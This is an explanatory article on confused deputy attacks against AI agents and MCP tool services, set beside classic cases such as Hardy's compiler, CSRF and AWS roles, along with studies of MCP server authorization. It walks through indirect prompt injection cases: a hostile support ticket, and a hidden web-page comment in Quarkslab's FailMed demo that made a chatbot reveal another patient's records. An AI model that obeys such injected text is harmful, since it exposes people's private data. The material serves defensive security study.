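# Confused deputy attacks on AI tool services, and connection grants as a defence

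## AI agents, tool services and stored credentials

In a confused deputy attack, someone who isn't authorized to use a resource reaches it through a program that is. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and issues commands to other software, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or post a message. That software requires a credential, such as a password or secret key, which often belongs to the agent or to a service working for it, not to the person who typed the request. This makes AI agents easy to use as confused deputies. Some platforms control the use of stored credentials with connection grants, which are recorded permissions for one identity to use one stored credential and can later be withdrawn by an administrator. How much protection a grant gives depends on which program presents which credential to which system.

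### How a tool call works

On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes code that sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model can reply with a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its inputs. The code then has the tool run and returns the result to the model, which either writes an answer or calls another tool. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that this loop can run many times for a single user request. Each round adds new material to the model's input.

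An agent's tools can run in several places. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose tools are functions inside the agent's own process, with little separating the two. Other agents send requests directly to an outside service, which checks each request by its own rules. Others use an intermediary, called a tool service, which carries out the call under its own credentials and returns the result. The agent's developer then doesn't have to handle the password of, say, a customer database, and the database receives requests only from the tool service.

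The common standard for reaching tool services is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The application that contains the model, which MCP calls the host, runs one client for each server it connects to, and the server offers the tools. The client can request a list of available tools by sending `tools/list`. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server replies with a tool named `get_weather`, which takes a city name or zip code. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the location "New York", and gets back text about the temperature and the sky. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can pick and invoke one without the user naming it. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads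 a month across its main software libraries.

A `tools/call` message contains little information about where it came from. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read it. Clients should include their program name and version in each request, but the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives debugging and compatibility as the purpose. The server therefore receives a tool name and some values to run the tool on, but not who asked the agent or why, unless another part of the request supplies it. An operator cannot infer this from the setup either, because a remote server typically serves many clients.

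### Accounts, tokens and OAuth

Authentication establishes who or what sent a request, and authorization determines whether the sender is allowed to make it. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a separate error code for each kind of failure. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives an invalid or expired token replies with code 401, which is confusingly named "Unauthorized" although it signals a failure of authentication. If the token is valid but lacks the necessary permissions, the server replies with 403, "Forbidden".

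The identity need not belong to a person. Databricks, a company that sells a platform for data and AI, makes the usual distinction between user accounts, which are for people working interactively, and service principals, which are for automated calls with no person involved. Administrators can give a service principal permissions much as they would an employee. Databricks also gives every app on its platform its own service principal. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, it is already common for people to lend an agent their own login instead. This leaves no reliable record of whether the person or the agent did something.

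Programs usually authenticate with a token, a string of characters that another system issued. Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An API key, a fixed secret that a service hands out to programs, also works for whoever holds it. The NIST post warns that bearer tokens and static keys "do not prove identity", and that such keys tend to give access to a whole service. A token can at least carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`.

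OAuth is the usual standard for issuing tokens with limits of this sort. The user signs in at an authorization server and approves a program's request for access. The server then gives the program an access token to present to the service that holds the data, so the program never needs the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the September 2026 draft of the next version, also lets a program obtain a token on its own behalf.

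MCP uses OAuth for servers that clients reach over the web, but makes authorization optional. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from the local environment. When a web server uses OAuth, the client must attach a token to every request, and the server must check that the token was meant only for that server. These rules cover only requests from client to server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical deployment, which may have a user, a host, several clients and servers, one or more authorization servers, and the databases and outside services behind them.

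The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server that calls another service to use a separate token issued by that service's own authorization server, and forbids it from passing on the token it received from the client. The ban is justified because it keeps a token for one service from working at another, but it also means that the token identifying the client stops at the tool service. Whether the next token represents the person asking, the agent or the whole company depends on the tool service's configuration.

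### One call through a support assistant

For example, a company might run an AI support assistant under a service principal named `support-agent`. The assistant reads customer records through `crm_conn`, a stored connection that holds the customer database's address and a single token that can read every record. Ana, who works in support, is allowed to see the records. Ben, who works elsewhere in the company, is not, but he can use the assistant for other things. An outsider with no company account can write support tickets, which the assistant also reads.

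Ben asks the assistant for the phone number of customer 4417. Suppose the assistant acts under its own service principal, no matter who is asking. The request then travels as follows.

| From and to | What passes | Credential presented | Whom the credential stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's browser to the assistant | Ben's question | Ben's sign-in token | Ben |
| Assistant to the model | The question, the developer's instructions, the list of tools | The assistant's credential for the model | `support-agent` |
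| Model to the assistant | A tool call: `get_customer`, 4417 | None | Nobody |
| Assistant to the tool service | The same tool call | A token for `support-agent` | `support-agent` |
| Tool service to the customer database | A request for record 4417 | The stored token in `crm_conn` | Anyone who uses the connection |

The record comes back by the same route, enters the model's input, and appears in the answer on Ben's screen.

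Only the assistant had proof that Ben made the request. The model needs no database credential because it only writes the text of the tool call. The tool service checks that `support-agent` may use the connection, and the database checks the stored token, which is valid for any record. Both checks pass, but neither takes Ben into account. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in MCP deployments generally, where the systems at the end of the chain evaluate a request by the MCP server's identity alone and have no information about the agent behind it or the purpose of the call.

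Some platforms already offer this. Databricks' *Connect agents to tools* describes a proxy that relays requests from the agent's code to an outside service. The code presents a Databricks token. The proxy authenticates the request, requires a permission called USE CONNECTION, and adds the outside service's credential from the stored connection. The agent's code never handles that credential, which helps because keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. But keeping the credential out of the code does not limit what the code can request with it.

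An agent can act as itself or as its user, and Databricks' *Authentication for AI agents* describes a mode for each. With app authorization, the default, the agent uses its own service principal, and all its users share the same permissions. With user authorization, the platform forwards a token for the user making the request, limited to the kinds of access the developer has declared, and the agent can act as that user.

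The second mode can fail unnoticed. If the forwarded token is missing, Databricks's helper function falls back to the service principal without raising an error, so the answer can look normal. Databricks therefore suggests adding a temporary test tool that reports which identity the agent is using, and having a second person try it to confirm that the agent uses each person's own identity.

In the support assistant, user authorization would pass Ben's identity to the tool service, but the customer database would still receive the one token in `crm_conn`. *Identity & Authorization by Resource Type*, a practitioner's guide to the platform, lists the stored bearer token as a case where Databricks has the caller's identity but the external service gets a single shared token.

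### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the results of earlier tool calls together, and it can follow text that was meant only as information. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". If the text arrives in something the agent fetches, such as a web page, an e-mail or a ticket, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no access to the agent.

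The outsider in the illustration can try this by sending an ordinary complaint about a late delivery that ends with a request to look up customer 4417 and put the phone number in the reply. If the model complies, it produces the same tool call, with the same argument, as it did for Ben's question, and the assistant sends it with the same `support-agent` token. The user may well be Ana, who is allowed to see the record but asked only for a summary of the morning's tickets.

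In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how systems should handle authority that an agent exercises on someone else's behalf, and which controls help against prompt injection. In the support assistant, a single tool call raises both questions. When Ben asks for the record, should access depend on the permissions of `support-agent` or on Ben's own? When the request comes from the outsider's ticket, should access depend on the authority of `support-agent`, of Ana, who never asked for the phone number, or of the outsider, who has none?

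## What makes a program a confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, in which a user destroyed the company's billing records. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission and wrote to it.

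### Hardy's compiler

The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Users started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file with a hard-coded name, `(SYSX)STAT`. To let the compiler write to that file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory.

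The billing file, `(SYSX)BILL`, was in that directory too. One user learned its name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considered the checks that a programmer might add to the compiler and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files in that directory. It could refuse the name `(SYSX)BILL`, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for writing debugging output had been correct until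 Tymshare added the license, which had a different purpose.

In Hardy's view, the underlying problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority. It had the permissions of whoever ran it, and the license added Tymshare's. The license was for writing the statistics and the user's permissions were for writing the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to indicate which of them a request relied on. The compiler worked as its programmers had built it; the word "confused" refers to this mixing of authorities.

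The file's name and the permission to write to it also came from different sources. The user supplied the name `(SYSX)BILL`, the license supplied the permission, and the operating system combined the two. Similarly, in Ben's request to the support assistant, Ben supplies the record number and the token in `crm_conn` supplies the permission to read the record.

Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler chose the user's authority, its attempt to open the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed permission to use things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

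### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the attack with a set of permissions, R. The set contains the pair (a, b) if a may access b, where a can be a person or a program. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent's action accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user, meaning the authenticated person who started the task, lacks permission to access the target, but the agent has it. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent runs the query with its own administrative access.

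Hardy's case fits because the pair (user, `(SYSX)BILL`) is not in R, but (compiler, `(SYSX)BILL`) is. Ben's case also fits, with `support-agent` as the agent and record 4417 as the target.

Taken literally, though, the condition also covers the statistics file. The compiler had permission to write to `(SYSX)STAT` and users did not, but nothing was wrong with the compiler writing there as a normal part of its work. The billing file was different because the user chose it, while Tymshare's own programmers had chosen the statistics file. Alan Karp made this choice the center of his definition in a reply to Mark Miller's thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026) on a mailing list about capabilities: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." That definition is too wide on its own, since it would include Ana asking the assistant for a record that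 she may see. It works better to combine the two definitions and call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own permission on a resource that someone else picked and had no permission to use.

The person who picked the resource may not be the one who signed in. When the outsider's ticket makes the assistant look up customer 4417 during Ana's session, Ana is the authenticated user and has permission, so the condition fails, and Siu and colleagues class the case as indirect prompt injection instead. But the outsider picked the record and had no right to it, so the condition holds if the outsider replaces the user in the first pair.

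### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

Security textbooks often show permissions as a table, called an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. For Hardy's case it would look like this:

| | The user's output file | `(SYSX)STAT` | `(SYSX)BILL` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | write | none | none |
| The compiler, through its license | none | write | write |

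An access control list (ACL) is one column of the table, stored with the resource, and lists who may use that resource and how. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds its own permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the two designs are not equivalent, although many people had concluded that they were because both contain the same entries.

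Their argument starts with how access lists and capabilities differ in what they refer to. An access list is attached to a file and names users, so a program that uses the file needs a separate way to name it, such as a file name that anyone can type. A capability is held by the program and refers to the resource, both identifying it and permitting its use. A program cannot make a capability from a name. It has to create the resource or receive the capability from a program that already holds it, and the giver can still arrange to cut off access later.

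Miller and colleagues use "ambient authority" to mean authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building where doors have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

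In a capability system, Hardy's compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file from the start, and each user would give it a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. The compiler would not need file names or a rule about SYSX.

A program that can select which permission to use can still be a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who carries separate keys but tries all of them at every door. That person can still open a door for the wrong party. Making the name of a resource inseparable from the permission to use it rules out Hardy's attack, because nobody can then point a deputy at something they may not use themselves.

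### Why a check on the sender can fall short

Tyler Close took the criticism of access lists further in *ACLs Don't* (2009). He argued that they cannot support correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because information needed for those decisions is lost between messages. An access list can specify whether the compiler may write to the billing file, but it doesn't record which user supplied the file's name. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* similarly describes the weakness as a product forwarding a request without sufficiently preserving its original source.

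Close (2009) worked through an example in a debate about CORS, a standard for letting web pages exchange data with other sites. A photo manager and a photo printer both keep files at a storage site, which checks only which site sent a request. The photo manager asks the printer for a new print job. The printer creates an empty file at the storage site, gives the photo manager permission to write to it, and returns its address. The photo manager then tells the storage site to copy a photo to that address.

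A dishonest printer can return the address of another of the photo manager's photos instead. The copy request again comes from the photo manager, which has permission to write to that photo, so the storage site overwrites it. The printer had no permission to access the photo and never contacted the storage site about it.

Ian Hickson, another participant, objected that the photo manager's mistake was to trust input from a site that might be hostile. Close asked what check it should have made. The photo manager could keep a list of its own photos and reject their addresses, but this resembles the list of forbidden files that Hardy had ruled out for the compiler. Close preferred web-keys, his name for addresses that contain an unguessable secret and give access to whoever holds them. With web-keys, the printer could not return a photo's address unless someone had given it that address, and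 the messages between the sites would keep the same format.

Some systems, such as Java and Microsoft's .NET, can check every program in a chain of calls within one computer, not just the last one. Van Kesteren (2009) quoted a message in which Close wrote that a browser cannot do the same across the web because it has no view of the separate programs running inside a site's page. A tool service has a similar limitation when it receives only a tool name, some values and the agent's token.

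Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple, did not accept that this decided the matter, and thought the literature on capabilities mostly concerned their alleged flaws and whether they could match access lists, which did not settle how to design a secure system. Close's example shows that the sender's identity alone is too little information, but not that the missing information can't be added. A connection grant also checks an identity, and whether the objection defeats it depends on what else the platform passes along and checks.

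Even people who favor capabilities disagree about what counts as a confused deputy. *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025) describes Alice, who keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet, and Bob, whose service tells her which files to update for a given word. If Bob names a wrong file, Alice uses her own permissions to overwrite a file that Bob chose but cannot access, as in Close's printer example. Mike Stay replied that this looked more like a type error, since Alice should accept only files of the kind that her word calls for.

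### What capabilities leave open

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), tested the case for capabilities mathematically. They defined a small programming language in which pieces of code run with different levels of authority, then gave the language two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks permission when code writes to a location. Under the capability rules, it checks every value the code computes or receives, and halts the program if the value is a write reference to a location the code may not write to.

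Both sets of rules stop code from directly writing where it lacks permission, but the access control rules allow everything that the capability rules allow, and more. For example, only the access control rules let code store a reference to a location it cannot write to.

To compare protection against confused deputies, Rajani and colleagues needed a definition of a safe program. For every location that an attacker might want to change, they require at least one of two things to hold when the program finishes:

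- The final value is the same whatever code the attacker runs.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

If neither holds, the attacker has used someone else's authority. The definition does not depend on how the attack works, so it also covers attacks in which the attacker never names the protected location. The results for their examples are below, along with results for two further methods that track where data came from.

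| What the attacker does | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied data | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the deputy a reference to a protected location, as in Hardy's case | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies to a protected location | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Supplies a value that decides which of two fixed values the deputy writes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
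| Supplies a value that the deputy writes through a protected reference already in memory | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Capabilities stop only the attack in which the attacker supplies the reference. In the other three, the deputy already has a legitimate reference, and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. Rajani and colleagues compare the second row to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into the input of a web server. They prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if the deputy starts with no references to the protected locations in its code or in memory. But a deputy without those references can't do privileged work, and they call the restriction extremely strong.

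The tracking methods label each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it, and keep values with a low label out of protected locations. The stricter version also applies the label when such a value decides which branch of the program runs. This version stops every attack in the model but also halts some harmless programs, including one with no attacker code.

In Rajani and colleagues' version of Hardy's compiler, the bill depends on the source code that the user submits, so the user legitimately influences a file that they are not allowed to write to. The definition therefore lets a programmer mark code that deliberately acts for a caller, and exempts that code. Someone still has to decide correctly which code to exempt.

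So a capability for the whole customer database would not solve the problem in the support assistant example. Ben would still supply the number 4417 as ordinary data, and the tool service would still use its own access to read that record. To prevent this, the service would have to require Ben's request to carry a capability for that one record, which he doesn't have. The proofs do not cover this case directly, because they restrict only writing.

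Supporters of capabilities have made a similar concession. A post in the discussion thread *Confused deputy* says that a deputy is provably safe if it accepts only capabilities to name things, but that many normal deputies don't meet this condition, though most of them are probably safe anyway. The exceptions are hard to find. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), Mark Miller said he knew of no automated system for spotting likely cases.

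### Theft, excessive permissions and insider misuse

The attacker in a confused deputy attack never holds the credential, unlike a thief, who can present it directly. The Tymshare user could reach the billing file only through the compiler, and Ben never sees the token in `crm_conn`. Replacing that token would lock out a thief, but it doesn't stop Ben, because the tool service will use the new token for his next request.

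Excessive permission is harder to separate from the confused deputy problem because it often makes the damage worse. Tymshare's license covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file. A license for `(SYSX)STAT` alone would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it as the destination. Hardy noted that any solution without capabilities had to protect this file too. Karp even wrote in Miller's thread that least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions it needs, has nothing to do with confused deputies. Least privilege does limit what an attacker can reach, but it doesn't separate the deputy's own work from the caller's within the permissions that remain.

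Misuse by an authorized person is a different problem. If Ana looks up a neighbor's phone number out of curiosity, she may be breaking company policy, but she hasn't gained any authority. A permission check would allow her request whether she used the assistant or opened the database herself.

### Forged requests on the web

Cross-site request forgery is a common attack on websites that recognize users by their cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with later requests. In an example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, an attacker's page contains an image whose address is a bank's command to transfer 1,000 to the attacker. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the command to the bank. If the user is signed in, the browser includes the bank's cookies, and the bank treats the request as the user's own.

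The browser is the deputy here. The attacker chose the transfer but has no permission to move the user's money, while the browser's cookies give access to the account. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a post on the attack, points out that the attacker doesn't know the cookies, so nobody has stolen a credential. The signed-in user is allowed to transfer the money, so, as with the outsider's ticket, the test gives the right answer only if we check the permissions of whoever chose the action.

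Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for both the user and the sites whose pages it displays, and a request doesn't indicate which of them it is for. Cookies are ambient authority because the browser adds them to requests automatically.

According to MDN, a site is open to forgery if it changes something in response to a request, relies only on cookies to recognize the user, and otherwise requires only values that an attacker can predict. The usual defense removes the last condition: the site puts an unguessable secret in its own form and rejects any request without it. In the terms of the Waterken post, permission for the action then comes from something the request must explicitly include, as with a capability.

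The secret does not help if the attacker can get the user to submit the genuine form. In clickjacking, an attacker lays a transparent copy of a real page over something else, such as a game, so that a click meant for the game presses a real button. Waterken also puts a secret in the page's address, so that the attacker cannot load the page.

### Access between cloud accounts

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, has the same problem when its customers let an outside company into their accounts. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a firm called Example Corp that monitors its clients' cloud spending. Suppose two of its clients are Alder and Birch. Alder creates a role, which is a set of permissions that someone else can take on temporarily, and lets Example Corp's account use it. Alder then gives Example Corp the role's identifier.

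Birch learns or guesses this identifier, which is not a secret, and submits it to Example Corp as its own. Example Corp requests temporary credentials for the role. AWS confirms that the request comes from Example Corp, which Alder trusts, and issues the credentials. Example Corp is now working in Alder's account on Birch's instructions. It is a confused deputy because it used its own permission to access a role that Birch chose and had no permission to use.

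The remedy is an external ID, a value that Example Corp assigns to each client and includes whenever it requests a role for that client. If Alder's ID is 12345, Alder adds a condition to its role requiring that ID. When Birch submits Alder's role, Example Corp sends Birch's ID, 67890, and AWS refuses the request.

An external ID, unlike the secret in a web form, can be visible to others, because Birch cannot control which number Example Corp sends. AWS requires Example Corp, not its clients, to generate the numbers, since each must be unique. It also tells companies like Example Corp to try using each new role without the correct ID, and not to store the role if the attempt succeeds.

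An external ID supplies some of the information that Close found missing. The check still begins with the sender's identity, but the request now also indicates whom the sender is acting for. This depends on Example Corp attaching the right ID every time, which is manageable for a firm that takes on each role for one known client. Hardy's compiler would be a harder case because, as Karp noted, the code that updates its log acts for the compiler rather than the person who ran it.

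AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, can write its logs to a storage bucket in another account. If the bucket's owner authorizes CloudTrail's service principal without further conditions, anyone with an AWS account who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write logs there. AWS therefore has its services identify in their requests the account they are acting for, and the owner can choose to accept only requests made for a particular account.

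Both AWS remedies can identify a customer's account, but not the employee who made the request. If the customer database in the support assistant checked for the company's ID the same way, requests from Ana and Ben would carry the same ID.

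## When the caller has no right to the data

Ben can get the record of customer 4417 by asking the support assistant an ordinary question, without tricking anyone. He isn't allowed to read the record but `support-agent` is, so his request meets the formal condition for a confused deputy attack even if he doesn't know that the record is off limits.

To refuse Ben's request, a program must be able to identify him, the record he wants, and who may see that record. The assistant can identify Ben and record 4417, but it has no list of who may see which customer. The customer database may well have a rule against Ben and would apply it if he signed in under his own name, but the only identification it receives is the token from `crm_conn`. Ben can also request customers 4418 and 4419, and the database's log will show the same token each time, as it does for Ana.

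*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in a real system. A company had mistakenly left its MCP server for customer records without authentication, so anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 internal records, with names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. As in Ben's case, the server used its own access for someone who had none, although Ben's request does pass two checks.

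### A medical assistant with a missing check

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant called FailMed AI to demonstrate the problem. Patients sign in, see their own information on a dashboard, and can ask a chatbot about it. The chatbot's model can call `get_patient_medical_history`, a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's data.

The test user, John Doe, was patient 1. He asked for another patient's history by patient number, and the assistant printed it. The application had checked that he was signed in before it sent his message to the model. But the function behind the tool ran its database query with whatever number the model supplied, without comparing it with John's.

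Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) saying that the model could access only the signed-in patient's records. The same request now failed. John then sent the chatbot a web page that posed as a diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for everything about patient 2, and the chatbot supplied it. The new sentence made the model less likely to request the wrong record, but the tool still returned any record the model requested.

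The fix was a few lines of code inside the tool that read the patient's number from the sign-in session, compare it with the requested number, and return an error if they differ. A shorter version removes the number from the tool's inputs, so the tool always fetches the record of whoever signed in. With the check in place, Quarkslab retried the web page with the first, weaker prompt, and the tool refused the request.

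The demonstration used one small model from 2024 and only a few attempts, so it doesn't show how often a newer model would follow the stricter prompt. The fix doesn't depend on that, because the comparison gives the same result whatever the model does.

The fix was easy, though, for reasons that don't apply to the support assistant. Each patient may see exactly one record, while Ana needs to see many, so checking her requests requires a rule about which customers each employee may see. The medical tool also ran inside the web application, where it could read John's session, whereas Ben's request goes to a separate tool service that receives only a token for `support-agent`.

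### Caller identity confusion

Huang and colleagues studied what MCP servers do in this position. They use the term "caller identity confusion" for a server that gains access to a resource through one caller's authorization and then uses that access for other callers too. They found three patterns:

- Some servers perform no authorization check and run any tool call that reaches them.
- Many obtain authorization once and keep the resulting credential or approval. Later calls reuse it, whoever sends them.
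- A smaller number bind authorization to the caller, so that a new caller has to obtain its own.

The second pattern can stop someone who calls before any user has signed in. After that, it offers no more protection than the first.

Huang and colleagues attribute the reuse to the model's position between the user and the server. An ordinary web application can attach a user's identity to every request. A language model is often run by another company, keeps no record between requests, and can't be relied on to forward anyone's identity. Developers therefore have the user approve access once and save the authorization, which also lets the agent keep working unattended. The researchers consider this a fault in how developers build servers, not in MCP, which allows a server to reuse an authorization but doesn't specify whom it should cover.

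One server in the study connects agents to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It authenticates at startup with a highly privileged token and uses that token for every later call. Anyone who can then call the server's tools can read and post messages under the token's account without stealing the token, and Slack cannot distinguish these requests from legitimate ones.

### How MCPAuthChecker examines a server

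Huang and colleagues built a program called MCPAuthChecker to search for the fault at scale. It follows each tool call through the server's code, because a server may contain authorization code that has no effect on a particular tool.

The checker first has to find the tools, which developers register in many ways. It recognizes seven registration patterns using CodeQL, a language for searching the structure of source code. It then follows the chain of function calls from each tool to any sensitive operation, such as running a system command, opening a file or contacting another service, and looks for an authorization check along that path. It records whether the check happens once at startup or on every call, and whether the result depends on the caller.

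Reading the code does not always show whether a tool authorizes the current caller. The tool may check a variable set to "authorized", but an earlier caller may have set it. When the effect of the authorization code in a tool's paths is unclear, the checker starts the server on a test machine and sends calls through a proxy, which records the inputs and results. If a call completes a sensitive operation without an authorization prompt or error, the checker infers that the saved authorization was enough.

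Huang and colleagues tested the checker on 100 projects that they also examined by hand. It found 92 percent of the true authorization cases in Python projects and 90 percent of those in JavaScript or TypeScript projects. False positive rates were between 4 and 5 percent.

### Results for 6,137 servers

The main study covered 6,137 servers from two public collections and found 2,846 (46.4 percent) insecure. The published breakdown by type covers only 5,400 servers but includes all 2,846 insecure ones, so the rate within that group is about 53 percent.

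Of these servers, 1,279 had tools with no authorization check, and 242 had tools that checked once and saved the result for later calls. The largest group, 1,639 servers, had tools that checked while running but relied on saved state or on partial checks that might not apply to every call. A server can be in more than one group.

Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization. The last two groups together contain at most 1,881 of the 5,400 servers, about a third. The headline figure also depends heavily on the largest group, which has the loosest definition.

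| Category | Servers | Insecure | No check at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 3,564 | 52% | 25% |
| Data science and AI | 399 | 55% | 24% |
| API and integration | 333 | 55% | 18% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 290 | 53% | 18% |
| Web scraping and search | 289 | 55% | 29% |
| Databases and storage | 196 | 47% | 9% |
| Security and testing | 119 | 60% | 27% |
| Analytics and monitoring | 90 | 62% | 19% |
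| Cloud and infrastructure | 70 | 46% | 14% |
| Other | 50 | 56% | 26% |

About half the servers in every category are insecure. Database servers, the kind closest to the support assistant's, are much less likely than most to lack any check, but 47 percent of them are still insecure.

Popular projects were no more secure. On GitHub, developers share code and bookmark projects with stars. Of the servers with at most 50 stars, 52 percent were insecure, compared with 65 percent of those with more than 1,000 stars, though that group has only 66 servers.

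In a preliminary look at 87 MCP-related projects with over 1,000 stars each, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. They reported all eight. Other people had already reported similar faults in two, and the latest release of another included a fix. The remaining five were still in the disclosure process when the paper came out, and the maintainers of one had worked with the researchers to confirm a fix. The researchers found too many insecure servers in the main study to report at once, so they have been contacting maintainers in stages.

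### What the measurement leaves out

Huang and colleagues examined source code and ran local tests, but did not test any live deployment. They count a server as insecure if it reuses a saved sign-in, even if it runs on one person's laptop and nobody else can reach it. A company might also put a firewall or a separate sign-in service in front of a server whose own code has no check. The results therefore show how developers write MCP servers in three programming languages, but not how many companies are open to attack.

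The local tests are also limited. A successful call shows that the saved authorization was enough for that call, but it doesn't show that the wrong caller can gain access unless the test simulates a caller the server should refuse.

The study's criteria may even be too lenient for Ben's case, because the "caller" is the agent or program that sends the tool call, not the person using it. A tool service could pass as secure if it checks the token for `support-agent` on every call and accepts no other agent's token. Ben would still get the phone number, because his request comes from `support-agent`.

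Zhou and colleagues studied deployed servers instead. They found 28,715 possible MCP servers through two search engines that index internet-connected systems, then sent each one an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 were live MCP servers, and 3,233 of them, or 41 percent, offered tools without any authentication. Another 29 percent relied on a fixed token or API key, which doesn't show whether Ana or Ben is calling if they share it. The remaining 30 percent used OAuth.

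Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues picked at random for a closer look were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The server with 5,000 customer records was the exception. However, their search could miss servers on private networks, where a company might well keep a tool service for its own staff.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose that a server create a separate session for each connection when the client sends MCP's opening message, `initialize`. The session would hold the caller's identity and token, and the server would check every later call against it. MCP removed both `initialize` and protocol sessions in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so the proposal as written no longer fits the current version.

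A server that must remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool input. A server that accepted a handle from anyone could recreate the same fault. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing the data under the user's ID, taken from a verified token, and rejecting the handle if another user presents it.

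### Reusing another person's consent

The MCP specification uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack that happens during sign-in, before any tool call. The deputy is an MCP proxy server, which connects MCP clients to an outside service and handles the OAuth sign-in with that service.

In OAuth, each program that requests access has a client ID. Once the user approves the request, the authorization server sends the user's browser to the program's redirect address with a short-lived code. The program exchanges the code for an access token.

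A proxy uses one fixed client ID for all its requests to the outside service. Its own clients may be able to register with it automatically and receive an ID each, a process called dynamic client registration. The outside service receives only the proxy's ID, so it cannot tell these clients apart.

Suppose Ana uses such a proxy to connect an agent to her online file storage. The attack then goes as follows:

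1. Ana approves the proxy's access at the storage service, which leaves a cookie in her browser to remember her consent.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, gives a redirect address on the attacker's own site, and sends Ana a link that starts a sign-in for this client.
3. Ana clicks the link. The storage service recognizes the cookie and the proxy's ID, and skips its approval page.
4. The storage service sends the proxy a code, which the proxy exchanges for a token to Ana's files. The proxy then creates a code of its own for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's address.
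5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, and can now reach Ana's files through it.

The attacker never learns Ana's password or sees the storage service's token. MCP clients must use PKCE, an OAuth safeguard that lets only the program that started a sign-in redeem the resulting code. PKCE doesn't help here because the attacker's program started the sign-in. The attacker benefits from consent that Ana gave for a different client, unlike Ben, who benefits from his company's credential.

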